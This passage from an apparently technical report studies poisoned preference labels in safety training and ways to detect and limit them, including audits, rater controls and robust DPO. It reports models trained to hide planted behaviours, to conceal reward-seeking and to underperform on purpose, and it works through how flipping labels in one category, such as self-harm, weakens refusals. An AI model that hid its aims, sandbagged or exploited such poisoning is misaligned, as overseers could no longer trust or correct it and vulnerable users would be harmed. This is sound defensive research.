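Results can vary widely between retraining runs. When Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings, the planted behaviour appeared in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the responsible examples lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other examples, as a control, had no effect. A drop of 15 points is only three prompts, and it is convincing mainly because the control had no effect in any of the three runs. A developer should therefore repeat both the retraining and the control with several random seeds.

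### Audits for hidden behaviour

The tests so far assume that the developer knows what to look for. In an auditing game, investigators examine a model without knowing which behaviour its trainers planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal this aim. The tools in the exercise included sparse autoencoders, and three of the four teams discovered the aim. In a later game by another group, investigators who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

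Human investigators can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The agent could chat with the model in every test, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Access in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
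|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many prompts that make the model write a user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best text-only methods. How the models were trained also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the time on the hardest.

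The most relevant cases are behaviours that appeared only on one subject or with one group of users. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. On one version of the model, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the best tools. None of the 14 behaviours was a loss of refusals in one category. A developer who suspects such a loss has an easier task than the agent, because they can test a list of categories directly. An open-ended audit is more useful for subjects and wordings that aren't on the list.

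Behaviour learned from preference data may be particularly hard to find from a model's activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with about 1 billion parameters, each with a harmless quirk tied to a subject. One group, for example, favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up. Models within each group showed the quirk about equally often but were trained differently. Investigators using an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, found the quirk in 41% of attempts on average, but in only 11% when it came from altered pairs in an otherwise normal DPO stage. Those pairs were altered by rewriting answers or adding new ones, so the result may not hold for plain label flips.

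The methods generally worked better when they could compare the model with a checkpoint from before the quirk was added. Developers usually have this checkpoint and outside auditors often don't, so a developer's own audit is more likely to find a shift.

### Telling poisoning from other causes

If a model's compliance with self-harm requests has risen and retraining with trusted labels removes the rise, the original labels caused it. Investigators still have to find out why those labels were different. Deliberate flips, random noise, honest disagreement and a new labelling policy should leave different patterns in the labels.

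| Cause | Annotators | Dates | Direction | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flips | One person or a small group, or everyone if someone altered the stored file | Start with one account, delivery or version of the file | Towards the harmful answer | Mainly one |
| Random noise | Many people, especially careless ones | No sharp start, unless the workforce changed | Equal error rates both ways | Most or all |
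| Honest disagreement | Stable differences between people | No sudden change | Varies from person to person | Contentious subjects |
| New labelling policy | Nearly everyone who received it | Start when the new instructions take effect | One way | Those the instructions cover |

In categories where annotators mostly favour the safe answer, careless errors are easy to mistake for an attack. Suppose trusted raters favour the safe answer in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and careless annotators get 10% of labels wrong in each direction. About 95 errors will favour the harmful answer and only 5 the safe one, although the error rate is the same in both directions. Deliberate flips would raise the error rate mainly among the 950. The error rate among the other 50 is hard to measure from so few pairs, so the developer may need to find more of that kind.

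Honest preference labels can also shift a model in one direction on one subject. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied sycophancy in three preference datasets and found that people's preference for agreement varied with the subject, the labelling procedure and whether the user was right.

Asking annotators to judge some of their own pairs again, without seeing the original labels, would help separate these explanations. Careless annotators would often contradict themselves, while those who sincerely held a different opinion would mostly repeat their choices. If many reliable annotators contradicted the stored labels on one subject but agreed with them elsewhere, the developer should suspect that someone had altered the file. However, a saboteur could repeat the false choices and look like a person with unusual opinions.

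The causes can also overlap. A saboteur who starts work the week of a policy change would be hard to notice, and a vague new rule could both increase honest disagreement and make the average label more lenient.

None of these patterns proves intent. Language models generated the answers in the OLMo 2 data, and Goodfire traced much of the shift to four of the 20 models. Goodfire describes the behaviour as having emerged naturally, even though the pairs looked like an attacker's work. Proving sabotage would require other evidence, such as access records showing who changed the labels after the annotators submitted them, or messages in which that person discussed the plan.

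## Labelling controls and training methods that limit the damage

Audits and model tests look for flipped labels and their effects after the fact. A developer can also collect labels so that no one person has much influence over a category, and choose a training method that reduces the effect of any flipped labels that remain.

### Who writes, who ranks and who assigns the work

In Anthropic's public dataset, the annotator who wrote a prompt also ranked the answers, so a saboteur could choose which subject to target. Suppose one annotator contributes 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, and 2% of everybody else's pairs concern self-harm. If this annotator wrote only about self-harm, they would supply 1,000 of the 2,980 pairs in the category, or 34%. If other people wrote the prompts and the developer assigned them at random, they would rank about 20 self-harm pairs, or 1% of the category. Separating the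 two jobs also makes trigger attacks harder, because whoever plants a trigger word in a prompt no longer chooses the label.

Capping each annotator's share of the labels in a category firmly limits the damage one person can do. With a 2% cap, a saboteur who reverses every label lowers the reward margin only from 1.10 to 1.05 in a category with 75% agreement, and from 2.94 to 2.62 in one with 95% agreement. The cap has to apply to people rather than accounts, since one person may hold several accounts. It also doesn't protect against a labelling company that supplies all the labels in a category.

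Labelling controls should also limit whoever assigns the work. In road-video simulations by Liu and colleagues, an organiser chose the raters to steer models towards higher or lower hazard ratings. The models steered in opposite directions differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. When a rule that ignored raters' past judgements fixed half of the assignments in advance, the gap fell to 2.8 points, with no change in anyone's workload. For a second type of model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5 points.

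The organiser's power came from knowing which raters were strict or lenient about which content. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the link between each rater's past judgements and the videos they concerned, the gap disappeared. With 16 past ratings per person instead of 288, the gap was only 2.3 points. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by withholding rating histories from the people who schedule the work. Fixing how many items of each kind a person judges is less dependable. It narrowed the gap somewhat for the videos but showed no reliable benefit for chatbot safety ratings.

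### Several raters for each sensitive pair

If three people rate a pair and the majority decides, a lone saboteur can't reverse a label on which the other two agree. Let p be the corrupt share of the pool, and suppose that the developer draws the three raters independently. The chance that at least two are corrupt is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table gives this chance for several pools, along with the chance of a corrupt majority among five raters.

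| Corrupt share of the pool | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Voting works very well in a large pool with a few saboteurs but hardly at all when 40% of the pool is corrupt. Corrupting 40% of thousands of general annotators would take an enormous conspiracy. But a developer might have only ten clinicians qualified to judge answers about self-harm, and four colluding members, or one person with four accounts, would make up 40% of that pool. Drawing three different members from it would then give a corrupt majority 33% of the time. Small expert pools are a weak point in the categories where labels matter most, and checking who the experts are may help more there than adding votes.

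The table is also based on the assumption that honest raters always agree. Suppose each honest rater independently favours the safe answer 95% of the time, and 5% of the pool always favours the harmful one. The saboteurs then lower the share of labels favouring the safe answer by 4.8 points with one rater per pair, but by only 1.9 points with a majority vote of three. If honest raters favour the safe answer only 75% of the time, the drop is 3.8 points with one rater and 4.4 with three. The majority still favours the safe answer more often than a single rater would, but voting no longer reduces the saboteurs' effect, because a saboteur's vote often breaks a tie between two honest raters.

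Labels on close calls strongly affect the reward model. Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs in a dataset with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

A developer can send a trusted reviewer the pairs on which raters disagree, along with any that a search for contradictory labels has flagged. If honest raters always agree, 5% corruption splits the vote on 14% of pairs, and the reviewer can correct nearly all the damage. At 40% corruption, the vote splits on 72% of pairs, and another 6% get a unanimous false label that the reviewer never sees.

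Developers can weight annotators by reliability instead of counting every label equally. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses estimates of each annotator's reliability to reduce the influence of unreliable labels during training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests excluding or down-weighting annotators who contradict themselves, although a malicious annotator who labels consistently would keep full weight.

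*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes fitting a reward model to each labeller's data and combining the results with a median, so that a labeller with extreme preferences has little influence on the outcome. The paper proves that the most a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the amount of data. This guarantee is weak when each person's share of a category is capped, because 20 or 40 pairs are far too few to fit thousands of features.

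### Protecting labels after submission

These controls don't help if someone alters the stored file. *AI Data Security*, guidance that US and allied security agencies published in 2025, recommends digital signatures, secure storage and records of where data came from. Labelling software could sign each prompt, its two answers and the annotator's choice together when the annotator submits the choice. Changing the choice later would invalidate the signature. Keeping every version of the dataset would also let the developer see when a label changed and retrain on an earlier copy.

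A signature protects a label only if the training software checks it. The malicious platform in Entezami and Naseh's experiment could skip the check or flip the labels afterwards, so a customer would have to trust the software or run it themselves. A saboteur's false label also gets a valid signature, because signing shows only where a label came from.

Asking annotators to confirm their stored labels is an unreliable way to catch altered ones. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many wrote a justification for the rejected answer. Language models can make the same mistake. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice 52% of the time when it had given only the choice, and 1.5% of the time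 when it had also given its reasons.

### Labels with a recorded derivation

A label that records only which of two answers was preferred gives an auditor no reasons to examine. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, designed a labelling method that also records the reasons. The language model Llama 3.3 70B first assigns the prompt a topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, five about the prompt (such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions) and four about the response (such as whether it is mainly a refusal).

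Eight fixed rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response. The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen answer. If the verdicts tie, the pair gets no label.

Suppose a prompt asks for a method of self-harm. If the model records the topic as self-harm and notes the request for a method, the rules classify a refusal as justified and detailed instructions as harmful compliance, so the refusal becomes the chosen answer. But if the model records the topic as benign, the same rules classify the refusal as unjustified and the instructions as helpful, which reverses the label. Anyone can recompute either label from the stored attributes without running the model again, but this doesn't show whether the attributes are correct.

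The stored derivation should make simple tampering obvious, because if someone swapped the marks on a pair, the label would no longer match its record. To avoid that mismatch, an attacker would have to change the attributes, which an auditor can compare with the text, or the rules, which affect many pairs at once. However, Lyu and Rahmani did not test any attack, and one corrupted attribute model could mislabel an entire category while leaving a consistent record for every pair.

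Even without tampering, the choice of model affects the labels. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models assign the prompt attributes, 9% to 10% of the 465 labels in their training set reversed.

They also compared the attributes with the votes of six people on 200 prompts. The model returned usable output for 192 (96%). All eight failures were among the 22 prompts that the panel's records marked as both harmful and about self-harm, so more than a third of those prompts would have received no label. In these cases, the model refused or encouraged the user to seek help instead of filling in the attributes. A developer who dropped the failures would lose training pairs in the category that most needs them.

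To see how the labels affected refusals, Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to tune Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, on the 465 pairs. They repeated the training with five random seeds and counted refusals by looking for typical phrases near the start of each response.

| Test prompts | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 45.19% | 40.82% |
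| 655 toxic prompts | 86.11% | 84.98% |

Over-refusal fell by 4.4 points, and refusals of toxic prompts fell by 1.1. Most of the training pairs favoured a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, which probably explains both drops. In a separate comparison, labels the same language model gave directly, without the rules, produced 5.1 points more over-refusal and no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The results suggest that recorded labels can train a model about as well as ordinary AI labels, but a phrase detector can't measure whether the answers were safe.

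### Correcting for random noise

Robust training methods accept that some labels are wrong and change the loss to compensate. An influential early version comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assumed that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, independently of the others, with ε below one half. Let ℓ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and ℓ′ the loss with the two marks swapped. The corrected loss is

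[ (1 − ε) ℓ − ε ℓ′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

Subtracting a small multiple of the loss on the swapped label cancels the average effect of the flips. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε, in which case the two losses change places. Averaged over both cases, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label.

At a flip rate of ε, the correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. That is four times as much at a flip rate of 25% and 25 times as much at 40%. At 50% the denominator is zero and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, no learning is possible.

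The method works well under random noise. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the preference labels at random. Training on clean labels scored 0.99. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99. A related method called conservative DPO, which adds a share of the swapped loss instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. The correction also helped when they applied it to a reward model and tuned the policy with PPO, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

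A category attack breaks the assumption that every label has the same chance of being flipped. If an attacker reverses half of the labels in a category that makes up 2% of the data, the average noise rate is 1%. Setting ε to 1% barely changes anything. When a share q of a category's recorded labels favours the safe answer, the corrected loss fits the reward model as if the share were

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

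The table applies this formula to a category in which 75% of honest labels favour the safe answer.

| Labels flipped in the category | Margin without correction | Margin with ε = 1% | Margin with the category's own flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

When 25% of a category's labels are flipped, setting ε to 25% restores the margin completely, but the developer would have to know which category to correct. If ε were 25% for every category, an honestly labelled category with 75% agreement would look unanimous, and its margin would grow without limit.

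Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out how to correct for flipped labels when each pair has its own flip rate. The ideal weights depend on the gap between the honest preference and the recorded one. In the category with half its labels flipped, each label that favours the safe answer should count three times as much as one that favours the harmful answer. This would restore the margin even there, but the developer has to learn the honest preference from another source, such as a small set of trusted pairs.

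Their practical method doesn't need trusted pairs. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and learns weights that keep the model's preference stable under the rewording. In their tests on random flips, it outperformed several versions of DPO. It would probably not help against a category attack, because rewording a question about self-harm doesn't change its topic, and a model that has learned the flipped preference would apply it to both versions.

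### Limiting the effect of a fixed number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assumes that an attacker can flip any K labels, instead of assuming random noise. Because a flip shifts the gradient of a log-linear policy by a fixed vector, a developer can calculate the length of that shift for every pair before training, even for pairs whose labels are already flipped. One defence, trimming, removes the K pairs with the longest shifts, and a softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

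The paper proves a limit on how far any K flips can move the gradient away from its clean value. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K longest shifts, and s the longest shift among the pairs that remain after trimming. The limit is

(S + Ks) / N + Ks / (N − K)

The first part covers the loss of clean information, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. This protection is weaker than it may seem, because the limit for trimming contains two terms in addition to S/N, which is the most that K flips can move the average gradient in ordinary DPO. Trimming can still do much better in practice, because removing pairs usually disturbs training less than the worst case allows. The guarantee applies only to log-linear policies, within a bounded region of training, and only if K is at least the true number of flips.

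In the main experiments, the researchers flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 pairs from a public dataset of Reddit comments. They measured how far each resulting policy was from one trained on clean labels, so lower numbers are better. Some versions also penalised movement away from the reference model's parameters.

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the longest shifts | Flips aimed at a target policy |
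|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The correction from Chowdhury and colleagues was the best method against random flips but by far the worst in this table against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. A defence that passes a test with random noise can therefore make a deliberate attack more effective. Trimming alone also did slightly worse than no defence against the targeted attack, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Most of the improvement against targeted flips came from the penalty, and trimming reduced the remaining distance by another 9%. Two methods designed for changes in the user population did better still, at 0.103 and 0.107.

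Even with no attack, the penalty moved the policy 0.069 away from the clean one. In smaller tests on three datasets, the penalised methods beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but they all did worse at 5%. On Anthropic's data, for instance, the distance from the clean policy at 5% was 0.015 for ordinary DPO and 0.039 with the penalty. An attack on one small category might alter only 1% of the dataset, so these defences could easily do more harm than good against it.

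The distance measure is also an average over all kinds of prompts, and the experiments didn't measure refusals, so a defence could score well and still leave one category permissive. Trimming might remove much of the honest safety data, because pairs that contrast a refusal with harmful instructions contain very different texts and may therefore have long shifts. A preliminary test with a small neural network gave broadly similar results at a 30% poisoning rate, but nobody has shown that the method protects a full language model.

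### What the defences cost

Collecting three ratings per pair instead of one triples the labelling work for those pairs, and more people have to read the harmful answers. The extra work is manageable for a few categories. For 2,000 self-harm pairs in a dataset of 100,000, it adds 4,000 judgements, or 4% more work overall. Doing the same for twenty categories of that size adds 80%.

Caps on each annotator's share of the labels are harder to apply where expertise is scarce. A 2% cap requires at least 50 annotators in the category, so a pool of ten clinicians can't meet it. If the ten share the work equally, a single saboteur can flip 10% of the labels. The developer could bring in less qualified raters, but these raters would probably make more honest mistakes.

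Majority voting also discards honest minority opinions. If each rater independently prefers the fuller answer 25% of the time, only 16% of majority verdicts favour it. Training on the share of votes instead of the winner would preserve the disagreement but also restore the full influence of every corrupt vote. Excluding inconsistent annotators or contested pairs can also discard honest disagreement, because contested pairs often concern the requests that most need careful judgement.

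This loss can increase over-refusal even when nobody has tampered with the labels. In a category with 75% agreement, replacing single labels with the majority of three raises the reward margin from 1.10 to 1.69. If the reference model answers half of the borderline requests in the category and β is 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the tuned model would answer 10% of them with single labels but only 3.3% with majority labels. Some of the extra refusals would turn away people with legitimate questions.
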